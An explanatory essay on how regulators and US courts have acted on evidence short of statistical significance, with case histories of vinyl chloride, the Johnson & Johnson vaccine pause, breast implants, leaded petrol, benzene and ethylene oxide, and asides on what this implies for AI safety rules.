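# Regulating AI Safety on Evidence Short of Statistical Significance

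## What does it mean to regulate without a statistically significant result?

Before writing a binding safety rule, a regulator has to decide whether the danger is real, often on thin evidence such as a few reported illnesses, an experiment on rats or the opinion of specialists. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences usually want a statistically significant result before they announce a finding, meaning that a comparison of exposed and unexposed people shows a difference so large that chance alone would seldom produce it. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and workplaces have often acted without such a result. Governments writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a harder version of this problem, because the gravest harms that people fear from AI have little or no accident record. The absence of a significant result can mean several different things, and how far the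 older practice can support AI rules depends partly on which of them applies.

### The p-value and the 5% line

A significance test starts by assuming there is no effect, for example that a solvent is harmless or that a drug does not cause a rash. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the handbook on scientific evidence for US judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) use the example of the jury panel at Benjamin Spock's trial for conspiring to break the draft law. Of the 350 people on the panel, 102 were women. The null hypothesis is that the panel was drawn at random from a population that is half female. Such a draw would yield 175 women on average, and the probability of a number at least 73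 above or below that is about four in a quadrillion. Even a panel with 155 women would have had a p-value of only about 0.04.

By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value falls below 5%. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this threshold in 1926, in a passage reprinted in *Too Many Probabilities* (Barnes, 2001). He called it "convenient", described it as his personal preference, and said that anyone who wanted a stricter threshold could use 2% or 1%. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, recounts how the statistician George Cobb asked why colleges teach the 5% level. He answered that scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because their colleges taught it to them.

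A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 4% therefore doesn't mean a 96% chance that the danger is real. People with statistical training also make this mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians and found misreadings in every group. The mistake also appears in US Supreme Court opinions and in Barnes's article, which warns lawyers about p-values but describes a p-value of 0.15 as a 15% probability that the choice of sample explains the result.

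### Five hundred workers

Suppose 500 workers handle a chemical and eight of them develop a certain illness. Among comparable people who never touch the chemical, 1% develop the illness over the same period. This 1% is the base rate, meaning how often the illness occurs without exposure, and at that rate we would expect about five cases among the 500 workers.

Statisticians model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *k* cases as e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the average number of cases. With λ = 5, the probabilities of eight or more cases add up to about 0.13, so a workforce of this size would have at least eight cases roughly one time in eight even if the chemical had no effect. Nine cases give a p-value of about 0.07 and ten give about 0.03, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if there are at least ten cases.

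A test like this can give a false positive, when the chemical is harmless but ten or more workers fall ill by chance, or a false negative, when the chemical is dangerous but nine or fewer fall ill. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chemical doubles the rate of illness, the average count is ten, but the count will still be nine or fewer about 46% of the time. The study's power to detect a doubling is therefore about 54%.

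The table gives the chance of a false negative for effects of different sizes, in this workforce and in one ten times larger. In the larger workforce, 50 cases are expected and 63 are enough for significance.

| True effect of the chemical | Chance of missing it, 500 workers | Chance of missing it, 5,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the rate by a tenth | 95% | 84% |
| Raises the rate by half | 78% | 7% |
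| Doubles the rate | 46% | under 0.1% |

The 5% convention caps the risk of a false positive at the same level regardless of how many people are studied, but it does not cap the risk of a false negative, which depends on the number of people studied and the size of the effect. A regulator who waits for significance therefore accepts a fixed, low risk of a false positive and an unknown, possibly very high risk of a false negative. Legal scholars disagree about which error does society more harm.

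The same figures show why a p-value does not give the probability that a chemical is harmful. Suppose 100 chemicals are each tested on 500 workers, and ten of the chemicals double the rate of illness. On average, the tests will flag about five of those ten and about three of the ninety harmless ones, so roughly a third of the significant results are mistaken, even though each has a p-value below 5%. If fifty of the chemicals were harmful, only about 6% of the significant results would be mistaken. Estimating the probability that a particular chemical is harmful requires the power of the test and some prior idea of how common harmful chemicals are, neither of which the p-value provides.

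### What "not significant" covers

When an industry objects that no statistically significant evidence supports a rule, the objection may describe any of three situations.

A regulator may lack a statistically significant result because nobody ran a test. For example, doctors may have reported eight illnesses among users of a product, but no one knows how many people use it or how often the illness occurs among everyone else. There is then no p-value, and objecting that the evidence isn't statistically significant amounts to saying that the question is open.

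A significant result may also be missing because the test was weak, as in the study of 500 workers with eight cases. A harmless chemical would often produce that result, and so would a chemical that doubles the rate. Kaye and Stern advise judges to describe such a result as "inconclusive rather than negative". Barnes cites a federal appeals case, *Ambrosini v. Labarraque*, in which the court took from expert testimony a rule of thumb that studies claiming to show no effect should have at least an 80 to 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The study of 500 workers had only a 54% chance.

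Another possibility is that a strong test found no significant effect. If 5,000 workers had produced 52 cases, a regulator could be nearly certain that the chemical does not double the rate. This is evidence of safety, and a regulator who wants to act anyway has to explain what the study got wrong. But it is evidence only against effects large enough for the study to detect. As the table shows, a study of 5,000 workers would usually miss a 10% increase, which would mean many more illnesses across a workforce of millions.

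A rule does not contradict any scientific finding if no test exists or the only test is weak. The rule relies on other kinds of evidence, and the case for it is as strong as that evidence.

### Evidence other than a significance test

The simplest kind of evidence is the case report, an account of one person who suffered harm after an exposure. It has no comparison group. Kaye and Stern recall that people once blamed lung cancer on the fumes from road tar, because many patients lived near freshly tarred roads. When epidemiologists compared rates, they found that lung cancer was about as common far from the tar as near it, and that it was strongly associated with cigarettes. Kaye and Stern think case reports are better for suggesting lines of inquiry than for proving causes.

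Drug regulators have the most developed procedure for using such reports, because trials before approval are too small to reveal every side effect and many more people take a drug once it is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach in 2005 in *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in adverse event reports, which describe harm that followed use of a drug, whether or not anyone has shown that the drug caused it. The FDA asks companies to check each report for signs that the drug was responsible, such as a plausible interval between taking the drug and the harm, no earlier symptoms, and no other explanation. If one or more cases look suspicious, the company should assemble a case series, a set of similar cases described together by dose, timing, age and other illnesses, to look for a pattern.

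The aim at this stage is to find a "safety signal", which the FDA defines as a concern that a product is associated with more adverse events than expected. A single well-documented case can be enough, particularly if the event is very rare among people who do not take the drug. But a signal is ordinarily a reason to investigate, and the FDA says these reports cannot be used to calculate the actual risk to patients. Many harms go unreported, while publicity or a lawsuit can sharply increase the number of reports. Often nobody has a good count of the people taking the drug, either. Analysts can partly work around the missing count by checking whether, say, liver failure makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all drugs. The FDA treats the resulting scores as a way to generate hypotheses and warns against using them to establish causes.

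In laboratory and animal experiments, investigators control the dose and the comparison group, so the result can be precise and may well be statistically significant, but a result in rats may not hold for people. *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (Davis, 1985), a study of how courts handle risk assessments, contrasts this with epidemiology, which studies disease in human populations but can rarely establish what dose anyone received. Deliberate experiments on people would avoid both problems, but most would be unethical. A regulator may therefore have a significant result about animals and an inconclusive one about workers, but no result on the question the regulator has to answer.

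When the evidence falls short of statistical significance, regulators can rely on specialists to judge the cases, the animal data and the chemistry. Kaye and Stern accept that some judgement is unavoidable even with good data, since deciding whether an association is causal typically takes more than statistics. Experts who read the same record can disagree sharply, as they did in the early 1970s when US officials were setting a limit for asbestos dust in workplaces. A research professor in New York held that no concentration above two fibres per millilitre of air could be justified, while the head of medical research at a Cleveland hospital saw no evidence that asbestos in itself causes cancer.

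### Legal standards and who applies them

Lawyers use the word "significant" in another sense. In US workplace law, a "significant risk" is one large enough to justify a rule, a requirement the Supreme Court set in its 1980 benzene decision. This legal sense concerns the size of a danger, while statistical significance concerns how easily chance could explain the data. Each can occur without the other. Kaye and Stern give the example of a company that hires 52% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. With enough applicants the p-value becomes tiny, but the gap is still three percentage points. The 500 workers illustrate the reverse. Three extra cases in 500 would mean six extra illnesses per thousand workers, a serious hazard if it is real, but the p-value is 0.13.

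The burden of proof also differs from the 5% convention. It determines which side has to convince the decision-maker, and how thoroughly. In a US civil lawsuit, the person claiming an injury must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, which lawyers often express as a probability above 50%. A p-value is not the probability that a claim is false, so the 5% line does not mean that science requires 95% certainty where the law requires only 51%. A plaintiff in *Giles v. Wyeth* misread the p-value this way, arguing that a p-value of 0.15 represented "85% certainty" and so easily met the legal burden. Barnes adds that the p-value accounts only for chance in choosing a sample. A badly designed study, a faulty measurement or a poor choice of statistical model can each ruin a result without changing its p-value, and a judge or jury has to weigh them all.

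When somebody challenges a government agency's rule in court, a further standard, the standard of review, determines how closely the court checks the agency's findings. Judges do not decide afresh whether the chemical is dangerous, so they may uphold a finding they would not have made themselves. US law mainly uses two standards of review. Under "substantial evidence" review, the court asks whether the record contains evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate. Under "arbitrary and capricious" review, which is supposed to be more lenient, it asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgement. Davis doubts that the difference matters much for risk assessments, since both standards lead judges to ask whether the agency had an adequate factual basis.

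Three institutions share the decision. The legislature decides what kind of danger calls for a rule and what evidence the rule can rest on. In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers' health, as far as feasible, "on the basis of the best available evidence", a phrase that does not mention a significance level. The agency gathers the evidence and chooses the rule, and courts hear challenges to it. The Secretary cut the asbestos limit from five fibres per millilitre to two but gave employers four years to comply, and unions sued over the delay. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that no one could predict precisely from the data how much harm the delay would do. It held that the Secretary's choice was essentially a policy judgement of the kind legislators make, and it required the agency to identify the considerations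 behind that choice.

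## How can a few cases show that something is dangerous?

In 1974, US officials cut the permitted level of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make the plastic PVC, by a factor of 500. They acted after a factory doctor noticed that three men from one plant had died of the same rare cancer. No study of workers had found a statistically significant excess of cancer, and a large study published that August did not find one either. Scientists nevertheless accepted within months that the gas causes cancer in people, and they still do.

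### Three deaths in Louisville

B. F. Goodrich, the largest American producer of PVC, made it in Louisville, Kentucky, by reacting the gas in vats that workers had to open and scrape clean. One employee, after 15 years at the plant, was hospitalised with what looked like a bleeding ulcer. Surgeons found angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that starts in the lining of blood vessels, and he died in September 1971. The same cancer killed a former employee in March 1973 and a third man that December. John Creech, the plant's doctor, realised that all three had worked in PVC production. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's workplace hazard research institute, learned of the deaths on 22 January 1974. These dates come from *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), in which the Second Circuit, a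 federal appeals court, upheld the new limit.

About 25 Americans a year develop this cancer, according to *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), the first report on the cluster from the Centers for Disease Control. By then investigators knew of a fourth death at the plant, from 1968. All four men had worked for at least 14 years in a section with about 270 employees. None had known contact with thorium dioxide or arsenic, the two substances doctors already knew could cause the disease. Union Carbide, Goodyear and Firestone soon reported cases of their own, and the Second Circuit counted 13 deaths by May.

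The limit at the time was 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). On 5 April the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Days later, a laboratory working for the chemical industry reported that two of 200 mice breathing 50 ppm had developed angiosarcoma of the liver. In October OSHA issued its final rule, the *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), which set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over the working day.

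The evidence that the gas caused cancer in people was much stronger than the evidence that the limit had to be 1 ppm. Dow Chemical, another manufacturer, had found no cancer among 335 workers exposed to less than 200 ppm. OSHA gave that study little weight because it was small and had missed many of the workers with the longest exposure. OSHA relied on animal experiments instead. The first mouse result, two sick mice in the exposed group, was weak evidence. Even if 200 unexposed mice had produced no cases, chance alone would have put both sick mice in the exposed group one time in four. By October pathologists had examined 36 of the dead mice from the 50 ppm group and found liver tumours in 13. OSHA conceded that nobody could say whether a safe level existed. It chose the limit partly as a matter of policy, and the court accepted this.

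The industry had received warnings long before 1974. In 1949 Soviet researchers found liver damage in about a third of the vinyl chloride workers they examined. Scientists at Dow Chemical saw liver changes in animals and in 1961 recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the industry kept its limit at 500 ppm. *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes how Creech found a painful bone disease among Goodrich workers in 1964, and how the company then asked a doctor at another plant to look for it "as quietly as possible". A University of Michigan team that studied the bone disease advised keeping the gas below 50 ppm, but a committee of the manufacturers' trade association refused to accept the team's report as written.

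In 1970 the Italian doctor P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, sixty times the workplace limit. By November 1972 European and American companies knew that Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, had found liver and kidney cancers in rats at 250 ppm, half the limit, and they had signed an agreement to keep his findings secret. The Second Circuit believed that the industry told NIOSH about Maltoni's findings in July 1973. Soffritti and colleagues, who drew on company documents, conclude that the companies mentioned Viola's experiment at that meeting but left out Maltoni's. The three deaths in Louisville therefore confirmed a suspicion that laboratory work had already raised.

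### How many cases should there have been?

The United States had about 213 million people in 1974, so 25 cases a year is roughly 1.2 per 10 million people. Falk, Creech and colleagues (1974) estimated in *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant* that about 6,500 workers made the gas or turned it into PVC. At the national rate, a group that size would average about 0.002 cases in three years, or one every 1,300 years. By the Poisson formula, the probability of three or more cases in three years at that rate is about two in a billion.

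Angiosarcoma of the liver is a signature disease, an illness so rare without one particular cause that a few cases point to that cause. Case reports lack a comparison group, but here the rest of the country could serve as one, and a significance test would have given a p-value far below 5%. Vinyl chloride is therefore a precedent for acting without a formal study of workers, but a weaker one for acting on human evidence that has failed a significance test.

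One of the calculation's several weak points is the headcount, which leaves out people who had left the industry, as at least one of the three dead men had. OSHA noted that nobody had located about three-quarters of the workers whose exposure began more than 20 years earlier. Falk and Steenland (1998), in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, estimate that tens of thousands of workers were exposed over the preceding decades. If we assume 100,000, the expected number of cases rises to about 0.035 and the probability of three or more to about seven in a million. The headcount would have to reach about 2.3 million before three cases in three years stopped being significant at the 5% level.

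The base rate may also be too low, because the national figure includes women and children while the patients were all grown men, and because doctors often missed the disease. In two of the four cases that the CDC described, doctors first diagnosed cirrhosis and identified the disease only at autopsy. If the true rate among such men were ten times the national figure and there were also 100,000 of them, we would expect 0.35 cases. The probability of three or more would still be only about one in 180.

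The calculation should also allow for the fact that Creech noticed the cluster first. Some strange coincidences are bound to occur in a large country, and people notice only the ones that do. About 90 million Americans were in the labour force, enough for some 14,000 groups of 6,500. If doctors were alert to a thousand diseases as rare as this one, there were 14 million chances for a cluster somewhere, and the probability of at least one like it arising by chance was very roughly 3%. This overstates the role of chance, because the three men all worked in one section of one plant, rather than being spread across an industry of 6,500 workers.

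The cases found later are better evidence on this point, because by then the suspicion was specific. Within four months of January 1974, three other companies had found cases at their PVC plants, which someone who thought the first cases were a coincidence would not have predicted. When Goodrich screened its Louisville employees, doctors found two more cases, one in a man with no symptoms.

A significance test can miss a danger of this kind, as it did in the industry's own study. *Mortality Study of Workers in the Manufacture of Vinyl Chloride* (Tabershaw and Gaffey, 1974), funded by a group of companies, compared deaths among 8,384 men from 33 plants with those expected among American men in general. It found no statistically significant excess for any cause. Six of the men had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. At the national rate, we would expect about 0.03 such deaths even if every man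 had been followed for 30 years. But the study tested broad categories, such as all cancers of the digestive system, and only two of the death certificates named angiosarcoma, so the six deaths were counted with more common ones. Employed men are also healthier than men in general, which hides some occupational disease, and critics at NIOSH objected that the study omitted most of the longest-exposed workers.

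### From a cluster to a cause

Ruling out chance does not identify the cause. The Louisville men shared an employer, a city and contact with several chemicals, any of which might have been responsible. In *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), a lecture to occupational physicians, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Epidemiologists still use the list. The right-hand column below applies it to vinyl chloride, using mostly the findings of Falk and colleagues.

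| Consideration | Question | Vinyl chloride |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Three deaths where about 0.002 cases were likely |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different places? | Cases at four companies |
| Specificity | Is it confined to certain workers and a certain disease? | No known cases among the Louisville plant's other employees |
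| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | 12 to 28 years of work before diagnosis |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | Liver disease came sooner in men who had spent longer cleaning vats |
| Plausibility | Does it make biological sense? | The gas caused the same cancer in rats |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know? | Earlier studies had found liver damage in workers |
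| Experiment | Does the illness decline when exposure does? | New cases nearly vanished after the limit fell |
| Analogy | Do similar agents do similar harm? | Arsenic and thorium dioxide cause the same cancer |

Case reports by themselves can meet some of these criteria. A good medical history establishes whether exposure came first and may exclude other known causes. Reports from separate places can show consistency. Strength is harder to show because it requires a base rate and at least a rough count of the people exposed. Case reports rarely show a gradient because they leave out people who had the same exposure and stayed well. The vat cleaners are only a partial exception, because Falk and colleagues compared 11 sick men with each other. Those who had cleaned vats for 20 months or more had worked an average of 15 years before diagnosis, against 23.5 years for those who had done it for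 nine months or less. Laboratory work is usually needed to show plausibility. Evidence from reducing exposure generally arrives after the regulator has acted, although with some drugs a doctor can stop the treatment and see whether the symptoms go away.

Hill did not mean the list as a checklist and thought none of its nine items essential. He described a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Over ten years, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when about one such death was expected, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one was expected. Nobody had identified the agent responsible, animal experiments had until recently offered no support, and Hill knew of no similar investigation. He still had no difficulty accepting that the refinery had been dangerous.

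Hill introduced the nine considerations for associations that chance could not easily explain, so they cannot establish the cause of a cluster that may well be a coincidence. But he thought researchers relied too heavily on formal tests. He argued that tests are a guide to what chance can do, but that beyond that "they contribute nothing to the 'proof' of our hypothesis". He also thought the evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the food they like.

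### A vaccine paused after six cases

In April 2021, regulators faced a much less clear signal. CDC and FDA (2021) recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of an unusual type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. The clots formed in the veins that drain blood from the brain, and the patients had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. All six were women between 18 and 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

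Clots in these veins are rare, but far less rare than angiosarcoma of the liver. According to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021), a CDC official called his comparison with the base rate "relatively crude" and estimated that women aged 20 to 50 were having at least three times the expected number of clots. A different base rate could shrink the excess. A later analysis, which ContagionLive's *Risk of CVST Following Receipt of J&J COVID-19 Vaccine Rare* covered, took its base rate from past records in one Minnesota county. Women in their thirties had 26.5 cases per 100,000 person-years after vaccination, compared with an expected 10.4, but the excess was smaller among women in their forties, who had 29.5 compared with an expected 23.2.

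The details of the cases were more persuasive than the count. Clots with low platelets are much more distinctive than clots alone. European doctors had just described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a modified adenovirus, and nobody had reported it after the two mRNA vaccines. A warning was also useful before anyone had settled the cause, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

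More cases followed, and MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) reported in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that 15 had been confirmed in about 8 million doses by 21 April, three of them fatal. Among women aged 18 to 49 the rate was seven per million doses. The CDC's advisers estimated that a million doses given to women of that age would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19, and they voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a warning. The pause also did harm, since the share of people in surveys who were willing to take this vaccine dropped from 49% to 19%. But the evidence of danger held up, and in December 2021 the advisers recommended the mRNA vaccines in preference to Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

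### The breast implant moratorium

In January 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked companies to stop selling silicone-gel breast implants and surgeons to stop using them. Around a million American women already had implants. Doctors had described patients with implants who developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, scleroderma and rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and some suspected leaking silicone was the trigger. In April the agency let surgeons use the implants again, but only in clinical studies and mainly for reconstruction after cancer surgery. It did not approve them for general use until November 2006.

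Marcia Angell, then executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained why the reports were such weak evidence. About 1% of American women had implants and about 1% had a connective-tissue disease. If the two were unrelated, about 10,000 of the country's 100 million women would still have had both. Doctors could therefore have reported thousands of genuine cases even if silicone had caused none of them.

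In 1994 a team at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women with implants to 1,498 similar women without them. Five women with implants and ten without had developed a connective-tissue disease, which is the same rate, but the numbers were too small to rule out a doubling of the risk. A 1996 survey of nearly 400,000 women working in health care found a statistically significant increase of about 24% in these diseases among those with implants, but the women had reported their own diagnoses after several years of lawsuits and alarming news. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed all the research and found no convincing evidence that the implants caused disease throughout the body, though it found that ruptures, hardening and repeat operations were common. The question is not entirely settled. In 2018 researchers at a Texas cancer centre reported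 higher rates of some of these diseases in manufacturers' follow-up data, but the FDA criticised their methods.

Kessler defended the moratorium by pointing out that US law required manufacturers to show that their implants were safe, and that after some 30 years on the market they had not done the studies. That is a reasonable ground for demanding data, whether or not the disease reports were right. But the public took the moratorium as confirmation that silicone was making women ill, and the evidence did not support that.

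Case reports later exposed a different danger from breast implants. In 2011 the FDA announced a possible link with anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, based on about 60 cases worldwide. Each year, about three in 100 million women without implants develop this cancer in the breast. If implants had no effect, ten million women with them would have about three cases in ten years. Further cases confirmed the link, and in 2019 the FDA asked one manufacturer to recall its textured implants, which accounted for most of the cases.

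### When cases are enough

The evidence on the lymphoma differs from the evidence on the connective-tissue diseases mainly because of how many cases were expected anyway. When that number is a small fraction of one, the evidence can hold up even if the estimated number of people exposed is badly wrong. When it is 10,000, even a small error in the base rate amounts to more cases than any plausible cluster. Case evidence therefore needs an upper limit on the denominator more than an exact figure. Where nobody can state even that limit, as with many reports of AI incidents, a rising number of cases may reflect only rising use.

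The illness also needs a clear definition, preferably one that a laboratory can check. A pathologist can confirm angiosarcoma under a microscope, and the CDC and FDA confirmed each vaccine report before counting it. Some women with implants described fatigue, aching joints and poor memory. These complaints are common, have many causes, and are easy to attribute to an implant after news coverage of a possible link. More such reports therefore add much less evidence than the later cases in the PVC industry did.

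Case evidence can also miss dangers. The epidemiologist Philip Landrigan pointed out in a 1997 commentary on the CDC's vinyl chloride report that most occupational disease looks the same as disease with other causes. Among the men in the Tabershaw and Gaffey study with higher exposure for at least five years, 12 had died of respiratory cancers, where 8.5 deaths were expected. The excess of about three and a half deaths is slightly more than the number of cases that alerted Creech. But chance would produce 12 or more deaths about 15% of the time, and lung cancer is so common that a plant doctor who saw those patients one by one would have had no reason to suspect the gas.

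## What do courts demand of a regulator whose evidence is incomplete?

The vinyl chloride manufacturers challenged OSHA's limit of 1 ppm in court. They argued that no study had shown harm at such a low level, and that every medical witness had admitted not knowing whether low levels were safe. The Second Circuit upheld the limit. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice who wrote the opinion, conceded that "the factual finger points, it does not conclude", but held that OSHA still had a duty to protect workers, even where research was deficient. One expert after another had recommended the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect.

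US courts do not generally require agencies to have statistically significant evidence before regulating. They ask whether the evidence meets the statute's test and whether the agency has explained how it got from that evidence to its rule. Agencies have lost on both points, sometimes even when their results were highly significant.

### Lead in petrol

In the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, which refiners added to raise its octane rating, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that enough lead is poisonous, but nobody could show how much harm the lead from exhaust did, because people also took in lead with their food and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. Researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, since everyone breathed some exhaust lead, and they could not ethically dose people with it.

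In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the agency found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. Refiners and additive makers sued, arguing that Congress had required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them by five votes to four.

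Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that something can "endanger" people without harming them, as a hurricane endangers a town even if it misses. Elsewhere in the same statute, Congress had let EPA list only pollutants that have "an adverse effect", so it could require actual harm when it wanted to. Congress had also dropped a House provision that would have required EPA to base its decision on specific scientific findings. Wright held that the agency could draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and imperfect data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

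The additive makers argued next that the harm had to be at least probable. Wright answered that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify a rule as well as a greater chance of a smaller one. By this reasoning, a regulator that would act on a 10% chance of an illness striking 1,000 people should also act on a 0.1% chance of one striking 100,000, since each implies 100 cases on average. Wright relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which another appeals court had ordered a company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was unproven, so that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of shutting it down at once.

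None of the many studies on lead was decisive, and the dissenters thought the evidence weaker than the majority did. EPA's survey of seven cities had found less lead in the blood of New Yorkers than of Philadelphians, although New York's air contained more lead. The survey supported the rule only after a reanalysis. In May 1973, researchers in Newark reported that children's blood lead had no statistically significant relation to traffic, and added, "We only wish our results were more positive." By November they had included another group of children, with lower readings, and had found the relation. Judge Malcolm Wilkey and two colleagues objected that outsiders had had no proper chance to comment on such late results. Their concern was reasonable, because researchers who keep adding data after a disappointing result will find relationships that do not exist more than 5% of the time. The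 majority replied that no single study had to prove the conclusion by itself, and that inconclusive studies pointing the same way make it more likely to be right.

In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit treated the 5% convention as a demand for 95% certainty and contrasted it with the 51% that civil courts require. The plaintiff in *Giles v. Wyeth* misread the p-value in the same way. The court's legal conclusion still holds despite the mistake, because it rests on the point that agencies, like juries, may decide what is probable when the evidence conflicts. In 1977 Congress adopted the court's approach by rewriting the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Later evidence also supported the majority. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline of lead in petrol.

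### Benzene and significant risk

OSHA wanted more latitude than this. Its policy in the 1970s was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the industry could manage. In 1978 it used this policy to cut the limit for benzene, a solvent and ingredient of petrol, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Studies had tied benzene to leukaemia, but mostly at far higher levels. For example, Turkish shoemakers who developed the disease at about twice the expected rate had breathed 150 to 650 ppm. When OSHA proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

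In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, meaning the largest group on the winning side when no opinion has a majority. Congress had authorised OSHA to issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, just as people consider driving a car safe despite its risks, so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. He argued that because thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA could impose enormous costs on industry for little or no benefit if the possibility of harm were enough.

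Stevens then wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. But this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions that erred on the side of overprotection if reputable scientists supported them. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Only three of the nine justices signed this part of the opinion, but lower courts have followed it.

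The industry's estimate was close to that second figure. Its witness calculated that exposure at the existing limit would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA might therefore have won by accepting the estimate and explaining why a risk of that size mattered. Instead, OSHA rejected the estimate as too low without offering its own, and said that it had to choose the most protective level regardless.

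Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, denied that OSHA had acted blindly. It had held 17 days of hearings, heard 95 witnesses and compiled more than 50 volumes of exhibits. Leukaemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear after exposure, and nobody had measured past exposures properly, so there would be no direct evidence on levels between 1 and 10 ppm in the foreseeable future. Marshall argued that any curve relating dose to deaths at low levels would rest on arbitrary assumptions. Requiring OSHA to put a number on the risk, he argued, would either stop the agency from acting or make it mislead the public with false precision, while workers bore the risk.

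Marshall also suspected that the decision would change less than it seemed to, because a very rough estimate and some cautious assumptions might justify the same limit. He was largely right. OSHA produced a risk assessment, estimated that lifetime exposure to 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987. That estimate is nearly 200 times the industry's, which supports Marshall's point about how much such figures depend on assumptions. The delay left workers under the old limit for another nine years.

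### Weak studies in combination

OSHA's next major test concerned ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilise instruments. In 1984 the agency cut the exposure limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm, and an association of users sued. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), the D.C. Circuit examined the evidence, which came from several imperfect studies, one study at a time.

At a Swedish factory, three of 230 workers developed leukaemia over about five years, when researchers expected 0.2 deaths from it. By the Poisson formula, three or more cases would occur by chance less than once in 800 times, so the result was statistically significant despite the small numbers. Critics objected that there were only three cases and that the workers had also breathed another chemical, methyl formate. At an American plant, Morgan found no leukaemia and thought his study counted against a link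 between the gas and the disease, although it did find significantly more pancreatic cancer and Hodgkin's disease than expected. Rats that breathed the gas developed several kinds of cancer in two experiments, but infections struck both colonies. In one experiment, leukaemia rose among rats at 50 ppm but not among those at 100 ppm, the opposite of what a simple dose effect would produce.

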